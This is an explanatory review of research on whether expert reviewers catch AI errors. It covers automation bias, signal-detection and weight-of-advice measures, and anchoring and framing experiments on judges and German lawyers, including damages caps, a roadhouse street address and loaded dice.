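# How well expert reviewers catch AI errors: evidence from experiments on judges and other professionals

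## What a human reviewer of AI output is expected to do, and how failure is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person the job of noticing and correcting an AI system's errors. This person, the reviewer, checks the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. Reviewers include a radiologist who confirms a machine's reading of a scan and a teacher who checks the marks from a grading program. Two bodies of research bear on whether reviewers catch the errors. Since 2001, legal scholars and psychologists have tested how judges respond to irrelevant numbers and to the way someone presents a case. In other experiments, researchers give professionals machine output, some of it wrong, and count what they correct.

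### The steps in checking one scan

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the result, and a missed bleed or a needless intervention can harm the patient. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For a single scan, it is more useful to divide the radiologist's task slightly differently, into forming a view, noticing any conflict with the tool's result, deciding which is right, and acting.

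Suppose the scan contains a small bleed and the tool gives it a low probability. To form a view, the radiologist has to look at the whole image, not just the highlighted regions. A radiologist who wrote down "bleed" before opening the tool's result can easily notice the conflict. This is harder if the low score was on the screen from the start, because it may already have shaped the radiologist's view, leaving no conflict to notice. Writing about scientists who take advice from AI, Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, distinguishes the skill of spotting a wrong suggestion from that of noticing that one's own sense of the problem has changed.

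A radiologist who notices that the AI output conflicts with their own reading still has to decide which is right. The tool may have a known weakness with small bleeds, or the radiologist may be tired and wrong. Gaube and colleagues list what a reviewer then needs to correct the output: the authority to change it, the skill and willingness to do so, and enough time. A hospital that rewards fast acceptance of AI output makes all of this harder.

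Experts can disagree with an AI's output without acting on that disagreement, even when they have little else to do. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings at similar rates, in 21% of instances with a planted error and 17% of instances without one. Some of this is harmless, since an expert whose own rating was right has no reason to change it after spotting the AI's mistake. But researchers who record only disagreement, or only final decisions, can't reliably infer one from the other.

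### Anchoring, framing and automation bias

An anchor is a number that someone sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it, whether or not it is informative. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Students spun a wheel rigged to stop at 65 or 20, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates. Psychologists still disagree about why anchors work this way.

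A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by describing the same facts differently, for example as a gain or as a loss. A tool gives the same information whether it reports "90% probability of no bleed" or "10% probability of a bleed". A radiologist who orders a second scan after only one of these messages shows a framing effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The review also raises the concern that generative AI makes the bias worse because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency.

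Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's number as a form of automation bias. It helps to distinguish them, though, because anchoring can happen without trust in the source. The wheel shifted the students' estimates even though they had no reason to trust it. In automation bias the source matters, because a person checks less when a machine has apparently done the work.

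Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the tool marked a harmless spot as one. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something that the system did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both kinds among participants who prescribed drugs with software meant to warn them of mistakes. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without software, apparently because they took the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong. A reviewer whose only task is to approve or dismiss alerts has no chance of catching an error that the system did not flag.

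### Counting what reviewers get wrong

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. A false override is a correct AI output that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one. A negative consultation is a case in which a person's first judgment was correct and the person changed it to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. (Some authors call this over-reliance.)

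*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for yes-or-no decisions in which the reviewer judges first and the machine then disagrees. In the terms above they are:

| First judgment | AI output | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resists the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The machine corrects the reviewer |
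| Wrong | Right | Wrong | False override |

The table excludes cases in which the reviewer and the machine make the same mistake. These cases still lower the detection rate, and examining conflicts between the two will not reveal them.

The detection rate means little without the false overrides beside it, since a reviewer who rejected every output would let no error stand. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say that one of them is present. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs to which the reviewer objects, *F* the share of correct outputs to which the reviewer objects, and *z* the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

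$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*d′* measures discernment, and it is zero for a reviewer who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive *c* indicates reluctance to object. In *EduPanel*, experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. They had some ability to tell good output from bad but were reluctant to object. Under the same model, experts with the same discernment and a neutral threshold would have objected to about 71% of the errors and about 29% of the correct outputs. Someone who looked only at the errors would mistake this lower threshold for a large improvement in skill.

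Studies also divide by different totals, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports negative consultations in 7% of all the estimates pathologists made with AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with AI help, reports them in 1.7% of the cases where people were right at first. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases and is right at first in 80 of them. The AI is wrong in 16 of those 80, and the reviewer gives way in 4 of the 16. The negative consultation rate is then 4% of all cases, 5% of the cases where the reviewer was right at first, or 25% of the cases where the AI could have misled the reviewer. The 25% figure is closest to what a patient would want to know.

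Negative consultations can be counted only if reviewers record a judgment before seeing the AI output, but in ordinary work they often see the output straight away. Asking for a judgment first changes the task and can protect reviewers from error. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Studies that use this design may therefore overstate how well reviewers perform without it.

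### How far a reviewer moves

Many outputs are numbers: a sentence in months, a mark out of 100, the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. A reviewer can go part of the way towards a number, and researchers measure the distance with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. For example, if a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software suggests 80%, and the pathologist settles on 60%, the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

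Whether this revision helped depends on the true figure for the sample. If it is 70%, the pathologist's error fell from 30 points to 10. If it is 40%, the first estimate was exactly right and the final one is off by 20 points. The revision reduces the error only when the true figure is above 50%, the midpoint between the two estimates. The weight is 0.5 whatever the true figure is, so it measures the AI's influence on the pathologist but cannot by itself show bias.

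The harmful version also might not count as a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a genetic test. If the true value is 40%, an estimate of 60% counts as correct despite being off by 20 points.

A sensible person can be expected to give advice fairly high weight, because when two estimates are independent and honest, their errors partly cancel and the average is usually more accurate than either one. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) therefore treat a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards the advice, as a rational benchmark. They pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a source that sounded poor, 37% for a neutral source and 48% for one that sounded good.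 By that standard, people mostly gave advice too little weight. The harm comes when a bad adviser sounds good, as when an AI system is confident about a case it gets wrong.

An average weight can also hide what individuals do. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright the other 30%. That person's average weight is 0.3, even though they never chose an estimate between their own and the advice. A hospital would need different remedies for reviewers who shift slightly on every case and reviewers who accept the advice outright on some. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it.

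### From judges to AI reviewers

Experiments on judges are useful here, even though most involve no machine, because judges ought to be hard to sway. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, describe them as "experienced, well-trained, and highly motivated decision makers". Judges must often give reasons, their decisions have serious consequences, and the law requires them to disregard certain information even after hearing it. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence on Judging*, add that society expects them never to be illogical or inconsistent.

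Judges are also convenient to test. Researchers run vignette experiments at judicial education conferences, in which participants decide a written hypothetical case and one detail varies at random between participants. If the groups decide differently, the detail is the cause. When the law or common sense makes that detail irrelevant, researchers know it should have had no effect, even without knowing the correct sentence or award.

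The inference from judges to people who review AI needs several premises, which later evidence can support or undermine separately:

1. Judges have training, experience and a legal duty that should protect them from irrelevant influences.
2. Irrelevant numbers and descriptions shift judges' decisions all the same.
3. Professionals who review AI output have no better protection than judges have.
4. AI output pulls on a reviewer's judgment much as an anchor or a frame pulls on a judge's.
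5. Reviewers do not notice the pull well enough to undo it when the output is wrong.
6. Behaviour in experiments resembles behaviour at work, where the stakes are real.

*Conclusion:* expert reviewers will fail to correct a substantial share of wrong AI outputs.

Requarth makes a similar argument, extending findings about German legal professionals, mammogram readers and estate agents to scientists who use AI, and says that any group that considers itself an exception has to prove it. The finding about estate agents bears on premise 5. Listing prices that researchers had manipulated swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Requarth concedes that nobody has tested the argument directly by following scientists as they use AI in their own field and looking for shifts they had not noticed.

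Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because, as Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all the anchors in earlier studies of judges arguably carried some information. For instance, a plaintiff's settlement demand is some indication of how strong the claim is, even when the rules of evidence forbid its use. A judge who moves towards it breaks a rule but does not necessarily reason badly. Studies that use more obviously irrelevant anchors, such as dice and a street address, are less open to this objection.

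The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found a clear effect of anchors on legal decisions. It also found signs of publication bias and preliminary evidence that legal expertise alters the effect. Guthrie and colleagues found judges somewhat less prone to framing effects than lay people. Other professionals may also be protected by feedback that judges lack. A follow-up scan can show a radiologist that a reading was wrong, but nothing comparable can show a judge that a sentence should have been 14 months instead of 18.

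The argument depends most on premise 4, which experiments on judges can do least to support. The judge in the experiment only has to disregard an irrelevant number, such as a street address. A reviewer of AI output has a harder task, because they have to accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, usually without knowing which it is. A radiologist who ignored a decent diagnostic tool, for example, would miss bleeds that the tool had found. Experiments on judges show that an irrelevant number can sway an expert, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. Measuring that requires studies that show wrong AI output to the people who would review it.

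## Judges given irrelevant numbers: damages, sentences and a street address

A US federal court can hear certain lawsuits only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In a 2001 experiment, Guthrie and colleagues used this rule to show judges a low number that they had no reason to use. The study, in which 167 federal magistrate judges took part, included a case where a delivery company's truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The company admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half did so straight away. The other half first ruled on the company's motion to dismiss the case, which claimed that it fell short of $75,000.

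Nearly all of them denied the motion, since the injuries were obviously worth more than $75,000. But they still awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000, as Rachlinski and colleagues recount. The lower average is 31% of the way from $1,249,000 to $75,000. In the meta-analysis by Bailey, Leon and colleagues, people moved a similar distance, 32%, towards advice from a source that sounded poor. The comparison is loose because the 31% comes from comparing two groups of judges, not from tracking how one person's judgment changed. However, the judges who saw the motion had just rejected the claim that the case was worth so little.

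The number may not have been irrelevant. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that judges could have read such a motion as a sign that the company believed the case was worth little. That is a weak reason to take $367,000 off an award, since any company facing a large bill has a reason to play the injury down. But the experiment also had no group that ruled on a meritless motion without a figure in it, so the motion itself might have lowered the awards.

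A later experiment by the same team avoids this problem. Administrative law judges, who hear disputes within government agencies, read about a secretary whose employer had fired her for complaining about a supervisor's ethnic insults. She found another job at once, so she could claim only for mental anguish. She testified that she had seen a similar case on a "court TV show", and in one of two otherwise identical versions she added that the plaintiff there had won $415,300. Adding that figure raised the median award from $6,250 to $50,000.

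Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, report that a separate group of appellate judges considered the same testimony. All of them said that it was inadmissible, but 87% said that admitting it at a trial without a jury would have been a "harmless error". They did not recognize that the number in it could multiply the median award by eight.

### Caps on damages

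Many legislatures cap the damages that courts can award, usually to limit what generous juries give. A cap should not affect the award for a claim worth a small fraction of it.

Canadian judges work under a cap of this kind. The country's Supreme Court set it in 1978, at $100,000 for losses such as pain and suffering. Judges know the cap exists, but they probably don't know the exact amount because it rises with inflation. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 115 of them the case of a software programmer whose neck injury in a road accident had left him with severe headaches and a hand that sometimes went numb. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. Half the judges also read a reminder of the cap, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 depending on the year. Their median award was $85,000, compared with $57,500 among judges who got no reminder.

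The effect was larger among 65 newly elected trial judges in New York, which has no such cap. Half of them read that the two sides had agreed that a $750,000 limit applied. Their median award was $250,000, compared with $100,000 for the others. No judge awarded more than $750,000, so the limit raised awards without holding any down.

The researchers raise a possible justification for the Canadian judges: a defendant who brings up the cap seems to fear a large award, and a judge could reasonably take that into account. In 2010, when the reminder of the cap came from the defendant, the median award was $100,000 with the reminder and $45,000 without it. The difference was smaller in 2011, when the reminder came from the plaintiff ($97,500 against $87,500), and in 2013, when it came from neither side ($60,000 against $55,000).

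The medians support this explanation less than they first appear to. Judges who saw the cap awarded almost the same amount whether the defendant or the plaintiff had mentioned it. The rises differ mainly because the judges who saw no cap awarded a median of $45,000 in one year and $87,500 in the next. Those groups had only 19 and 14 judges, so chance or differences between the two years' judges could explain the gap. The New York result doesn't depend on who mentioned the cap, because both sides had agreed to it.

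### The previous defendant, and months or years

The sentence that a judge has just given one offender contains no information about what an unrelated offender deserves. Rachlinski and colleagues therefore asked three groups of judges to sentence two defendants and varied only which came first. One had committed manslaughter. The other had committed a lesser crime: for military judges, threatening a fellow service member with an unloaded pistol, and for Arizona and Dutch judges, pushing a colleague into his own living room and shoving him around. The average sentences, in years, were:

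| Judges | Crime | Lesser crime sentenced first | Manslaughter sentenced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 military judges | Threat | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| | Manslaughter | 6.65 | 8.52 |
| 39 Arizona judges | Assault | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| | Manslaughter | 9.06 | 9.12 |
| 62 Dutch judges | Assault | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| | Manslaughter | 5.79 | 6.46 |

The Dutch figures include suspended sentences. In all three groups, judges punished the lesser crime more heavily if they had just sentenced a killer. No group showed the opposite effect, which might have occurred if a scuffle in a living room looked trivial after a fatal stabbing.

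Only the military judges also changed their manslaughter sentences, which were 28% longer when that case came first. The Arizona averages differ by about three weeks and the Dutch averages by eight months, but a gap at least as large as the Dutch one would occur by chance about 31% of the time if the order had no effect (p = 0.31). With 62 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so the Dutch result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that the judges resisted. In *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a later post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers describe shorter sentences for the serious offender as if they were the general result, although only the military judges clearly gave them.

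The researchers are not sure why manslaughter sentences were harder to shift. They suggest that judges may feel freer to lengthen a short sentence than to shorten a long one. Experience might also explain the difference, because the military judges were new to the bench while the Arizona and Dutch judges had served for 11.5 and 13.2 years on average. But the Arizona and Dutch judges still changed their sentences for assault. The researchers also did not find that longer service protected judges in the two experiments where they tested for it, one on units of time and one on comparable awards.

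In the experiment on units, the judges were not given a number. The researchers asked 135 judges at a conference in Denver to sentence a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. Half filled in a blank marked "years" and half a blank marked "months". The average sentence was 9.7 years among those who answered in years and 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years, among those who answered in months. A quarter of the judges who answered in years gave more than 12.5 years, compared with only one of the 60 who answered in months.

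The researchers doubt that the judges here took the word "years" as a clue to a graver offence. Judges from some places might, since New York, for instance, sets sentences for minor crimes in months and for serious ones in years, but the difference ran through the whole range of sentences and not just among a few such judges. Judges also hardly need to be told that manslaughter is serious. The result doesn't mean states that sentence in months are more lenient, since judges probably get used to the unit they work with.

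### A roadhouse and its street number

In 2026 Rachlinski and Wistrich published an experiment with an even less relevant number, a street address. They report that it influenced the decisions of 563 judges from many jurisdictions. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy describes the design and gives figures for 526 judges. In the case, a roadhouse had a band play on its outside deck late into the evening, which disturbed the neighbours and broke a local noise ordinance. The judges had to choose a fine that would deter a repeat and reflect the disruption. The roadhouse was named after its address, and half the judges were told it was called "Roadhouse 58" and the other half "Roadhouse 11,866".

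The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866 (p = 0.04). The address doesn't seem to justify the difference. If anything, a five-digit street number suggests a long road out of town with fewer neighbours to disturb, which would call for a lower fine. McKinney's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes a version of the test with municipal judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada, in which the larger number again led to higher fines.

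The two groups' fines overlapped heavily, despite the 68% rise in the median. If the groups were of equal size, the test statistic implies that a randomly chosen judge who saw 11,866 would have set a higher fine than a randomly chosen judge from the other group about 55% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% if the number had no effect.

Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866. Without them, the difference in fines between Roadhouse 11,866 and Roadhouse 58 would no longer be statistically significant (p would be about 0.13), by a rough calculation that assumes nearly all the fines for Roadhouse 58 were below $11,866. It would be unfair to drop these judges, since the number plainly influenced them most. But the evidence that the address nudged the remaining judges is weaker than the medians suggest, and a few judges adopting an irrelevant number outright is a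 different problem from a whole bench drifting towards it.

The address result therefore shows that a number can influence judges without carrying any information, but not that meaningless numbers have large effects on most judges. The effects were larger for numbers and units that seemed relevant to the case, such as another plaintiff's award or a legal maximum.

### Hypothetical cases and real ones

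The judges in these experiments decided hypothetical cases, with a page or so of facts and no arguments from lawyers. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the judges were probably less motivated to get the damages right than in a real case, and might have been looking for a simple cue. In their review of research on judges, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) call it "less certain" that judges use the same mental shortcuts in actual cases.

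Judges in real cases also often have to justify their decisions, and in general psychological research, people who must explain a choice rely less on anchors. The team tested this by asking judges to explain their awards in the secretary's case, and the $415,300 figure influenced them just as before. But the test covered only one feature of real judging, and explaining an award on a questionnaire is a smaller burden than writing an opinion that a higher court may overturn.

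Court records provide more direct evidence but are harder to interpret. In the 1970s the psychologists Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni studied how judges set bail. The judges said they weighed the charge, the defendant's record, ties to the community and several other factors, and claimed to ignore the prosecutor's recommendation. In practice they followed it almost exclusively. Judges and prosecutors may agree because they consider the same facts important, so Ebbesen and Konečni also gave judges hypothetical cases that varied the recommendation separately. It still had a strong influence.

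A well-known study of Israeli parole hearings shows how records can mislead. Judges granted parole in about 69% of cases at the start of the day and in fewer than 20% just before lunch. Many readers attributed the drop to hunger, but critics pointed out that the judges heard prisoners with lawyers earliest in each session, and that these prisoners succeed twice as often as those without.

The most useful field evidence comes from clerical mistakes. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied Maryland criminal cases in which an incorrectly completed sentencing form gave the judge the wrong recommended sentence. These mistakes had no obvious connection with how much punishment a defendant deserved, but the wrong recommendations influenced the sentences, according to Rachlinski and colleagues. The judges were supposed to consult the recommendation and had no warning that it was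 wrong, so they resemble a reviewer given a faulty AI output much more closely than judges who read about a roadhouse do.

Findings from real courts do not always match those from the laboratory. Shari Diamond and colleagues watched videotapes of actual jury deliberations and concluded that the danger from figures suggested by lawyers "appear[s] to be overstated". Their finding doesn't transfer directly to a judge sitting alone, because the jurors deliberated in groups, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect is as large in a courtroom as in the laboratory. The Maryland study, however, makes it hard to believe that the effect disappears in court.

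### A list of comparable awards

Examples from other cases might help judges who struggle to turn an injury into a sum of money. Rachlinski and colleagues tested this with 242 judges in Ohio. The judges read about a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit him. He mentioned a case on television in which "a victim like me" had won an award. One-third of the judges read no amount for that award, one-third read $150,000 and one-third read $10 million. All of the judges read that they had ruled the remark irrelevant.

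Half of each group also read a paragraph recalling a newspaper article about three awards that Ohio courts had upheld on appeal:

- $214,000 for the loss of a thumb
- $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain
- $11,000,000 for a 24-year-old left quadriplegic with severe brain damage

The median awards, from the 226 judges who gave one, were:

| Figure in the teacher's remark | Without the list | With the list |
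|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| None | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without the list, the low figure lowered the median award to the teacher by $250,000, and the high figure, $10 million, raised it by the same amount. With the list, the low figure still lowered the median by $250,000, but the high figure made no difference. This was because the median rose to $1 million among judges who saw no figure, while it stayed at $1 million among those who saw the high one.

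The statistical tests gave mixed results for the high figure. A few judges give enormous sums in cases like this, so the researchers analysed the awards in more than one way. A regression on the medians showed clear effects of both figures. A second regression used the square roots of the awards to reduce the influence of the largest ones, and it showed an effect of the low figure (p = 0.05) but not of the high one (p = 0.41). A test based on the ranking of the awards also showed no reliable difference between judges who saw $10 million and judges who saw no amount (p = 0.37).

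One possible reason is that judges favour round numbers, so a small change in a group of about 35 can move the median a whole step, from $750,000 to $1 million. In the blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers write that every anchor they tested influenced judges, but on these tests the effect of the $10 million figure is doubtful. Extreme figures may work less well. According to a research summary from Palo Alto University, absurdly high demands have less influence than merely high ones, though they still have some. If the $10 million figure had little effect to begin with, the experiment cannot show that the list removed that effect.

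The list probably helped only partly, because it was itself a set of anchors. The closest match to a lost arm was a lost leg, at $1,050,000, and the median award was $1 million in two of the three groups that read the list. That may be an improvement, since judges should consider what courts have awarded for similar injuries. But nobody knows the correct award for the teacher's arm, so the experiment can't show whether the list made judges more accurate.

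The list did not bring the judges into close agreement either. Among judges who read it and saw no television figure, the middle half of the awards ran from $750,000 to $2.5 million. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remedy may be to narrow judges' discretion with tight sentencing guidelines and fixed schedules of damages. Such limits would leave judges less room to fit an award to the individual case, and irrelevant numbers could still influence awards within the permitted range.

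## German lawyers who rolled dice before sentencing, and why anchors work

A judge who reads about a "Roadhouse 11,866" might suspect that the number was included for a reason, since people in experiments tend to assume that whatever the researchers mention is useful. To avoid this problem, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German lawyers produce the number themselves by rolling dice. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports three experiments on sentencing and a fourth on how the number affected the lawyers' thinking.

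### A journalist, a random demand and loaded dice

In the first experiment, 42 experienced legal professionals read the case file for an alleged rape. During a break, a journalist phoned to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, for some participants, three years. A journalist has no say in sentencing, though participants might still have taken the question as a hint of what the public expects.

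The next two experiments, described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich 2006), used a simpler case, in which a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. At an educational conference, 39 practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, read the file and the relevant law. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Each participant said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then sentenced the woman as if they were the judge.

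Some participants may not have believed the statement, so in the third experiment 52 junior lawyers with a little courtroom experience rolled the dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same two demands, three months or nine months.

The sample sizes and effect sizes in the table below come from Bystranowski and colleagues. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The sentencing figures come from secondary accounts: The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* for the journalist experiment, The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* for the random demand experiment, and a passage by Daniel Kahneman on the quotation site Quotewise for the dice experiment.

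| Source of the number | Participants | Low and high numbers | Average sentences | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | 1 and 3 years | 32% longer after the high number | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months | 0.71 |
| Demand set by loaded dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | About 5 and 8 months | 0.80 |

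Kahneman puts the effect of the dice at 50%, because the sentences differed by three months when the demands differed by six. The same calculation gives about 33% for the judges and prosecutors. Kahneman describes the people who rolled the dice as judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench, but Englich describes them as junior lawyers. The mistake may come from a 2001 experiment, whose participants had fifteen years' experience on average, according to *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021). Only one of the two experiments with openly random demands tested experienced judges and prosecutors, and it had 39 participants.

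With so few people, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the judges and prosecutors runs from a *d* of almost zero to about 1.4. By a rough calculation, even if the true effects were as large as reported, all three experiments would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. That isn't unlikely enough to discredit the results, but the true effects are probably somewhat smaller. The experiments also lacked a control group that saw no demand, so they can't show whether the high demand raised sentences, the low one reduced them, or both.

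After passing sentence, 79% of the junior lawyers said that the dice number had been irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggests that some of the other 21% may have realised that it had influenced them. Most of the group knew that the number was worthless, but the group's sentences were still higher when the number was higher.

A later experiment allows a comparison with an ordinary demand. Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, gave a very similar shoplifting case to junior lawyers and to students of other subjects, 163 people in all. The prosecutor again demanded three or nine months, but nobody described the demand as random, and the defence always asked for one month. Before sentencing, participants spent ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event from their own lives. The average sentences, in months, were:

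| Participants | Mood | After a demand of 3 months | After a demand of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.85 | 7.44 |
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.42 | 8.60 |
| Students | Sad | 3.07 | 6.19 |
| Students | Happy | 5.02 | 5.28 |

A prosecutor's apparently genuine demand moved junior lawyers' sentences about as far as a number they had rolled themselves. These results come from separate experiments, and the defence's demand may have weakened the effect in the later one. They still contrast with the research on advice, where people gave less weight to a source that sounded poor.

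The lawyers also felt more certain of their sentences than the students, rating their certainty at 6.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with the students' 4.8. In another experiment that Englich describes, specialists in criminal law were more confident than other legal professionals, but confidence was unrelated to how much the prosecutor's demand influenced them. On this evidence, a hospital or court that supervised its most confident reviewers less would have no reason to expect them to be better at resisting a wrong number.

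### When the second opinion has seen the first

A defence lawyer ought to counteract a high demand from the prosecution. In 2005, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used the rape case to test whether defence lawyers do. The lawyers recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor had asked for 34 months rather than 12. They described strategies such as asking for the lowest possible sentence, and none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor.

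The researchers then gave each defence lawyer's recommendation, together with the prosecutor's demand, to a judge or prosecutor who played the judge. These participants also gave longer sentences after the higher demand. A statistical analysis suggested that most of the prosecutor's influence reached them through the defence lawyer's number. The same could happen if a hospital asked a second doctor to check a first doctor's review of an AI output. If both doctors have seen the output, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who formed their opinions independently.

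Englich and Viola Rost ran an experiment in which they gave participants either strong or weak arguments for the defence, as rated beforehand by experienced judges. The prosecutor's number affected the sentence, but the strength of the arguments had no detectable effect, even though participants could tell which arguments were strong.

### Two explanations

Mussweiler and Strack's explanation is selective accessibility, which means that an anchor makes some facts easier to recall than others. In the shoplifting case it would work like this:

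1. The lawyer considers whether nine months could be the right sentence.
2. To test the idea, the lawyer looks for facts that fit it, such as the eleven earlier thefts.
3. Those facts then come to mind more easily than facts in the woman's favour.
4. The lawyer relies on them when choosing a sentence and ends up closer to nine months.

The fourth study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested the third step. Legal professionals rolled the dice and compared the result with the sentence they thought right. Before sentencing, they sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory as fast as they could. Those who had rolled the high number sorted incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled the low one. This suggests that the number affected how they thought about the case. It doesn't show that the change in their thinking caused the longer sentences, since the dice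 could have affected both separately.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a different explanation, scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how long a given sentence seems but not how serious the case seems. Suppose a lawyer reads the file and concludes that the theft is fairly serious for shoplifting. The lawyer must then turn that judgment into a number of months, and there is no natural way to convert it. Five months seems short to a lawyer who has just considered nine, so a "fairly serious" theft seems to need more, but it already seems long to a lawyer who has just considered three. Two lawyers can therefore agree completely about how serious the theft is and still choose different sentences.

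Some findings from legal research fit this explanation well. Bystranowski and colleagues describe work by Kahneman and others on punitive damages, in which people agreed fairly closely on how outrageous an act was and how much it deserved punishment, but much less on the dollar amount. They also cite an experiment in which a larger demand from the plaintiff raised the damages participants awarded but did not change how badly hurt they thought the plaintiff was. The explanation also fits the American judges who gave longer sentences when sentencing in years than in months, since they saw no number that could have brought matching facts to mind.

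An experiment on the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is harder to explain this way. Strack and Mussweiler found that suggesting a possible height for the gate affected estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. Both estimates are in metres, so if the suggested number only changed what counts as a large number of metres, it should have affected both about equally.

### What each explanation predicts for a reviewer of AI output

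A pathologist might read that software has put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 80% before looking at the slide. If selective accessibility is right, the pathologist will then look for signs that 80% is correct and notice the crowded regions more than the sparse ones. This changes the pathologist's view of the sample, so it may also affect other judgments about it. Working harder may not help, because a more thorough search can turn up more facts that fit the number. A radiologist who only has to say whether a scan shows a bleed faces the same danger, since a positive result from a tool would prompt a search for signs of bleeding.

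Under scale distortion, the pathologist forms the same impression of the slide as without the software but writes down a higher percentage. Reference slides with known percentages should then help, because they show what 40% or 80% looks like. The radiologist should be largely unaffected, because answering "bleed" or "no bleed" does not require converting an impression into a number.

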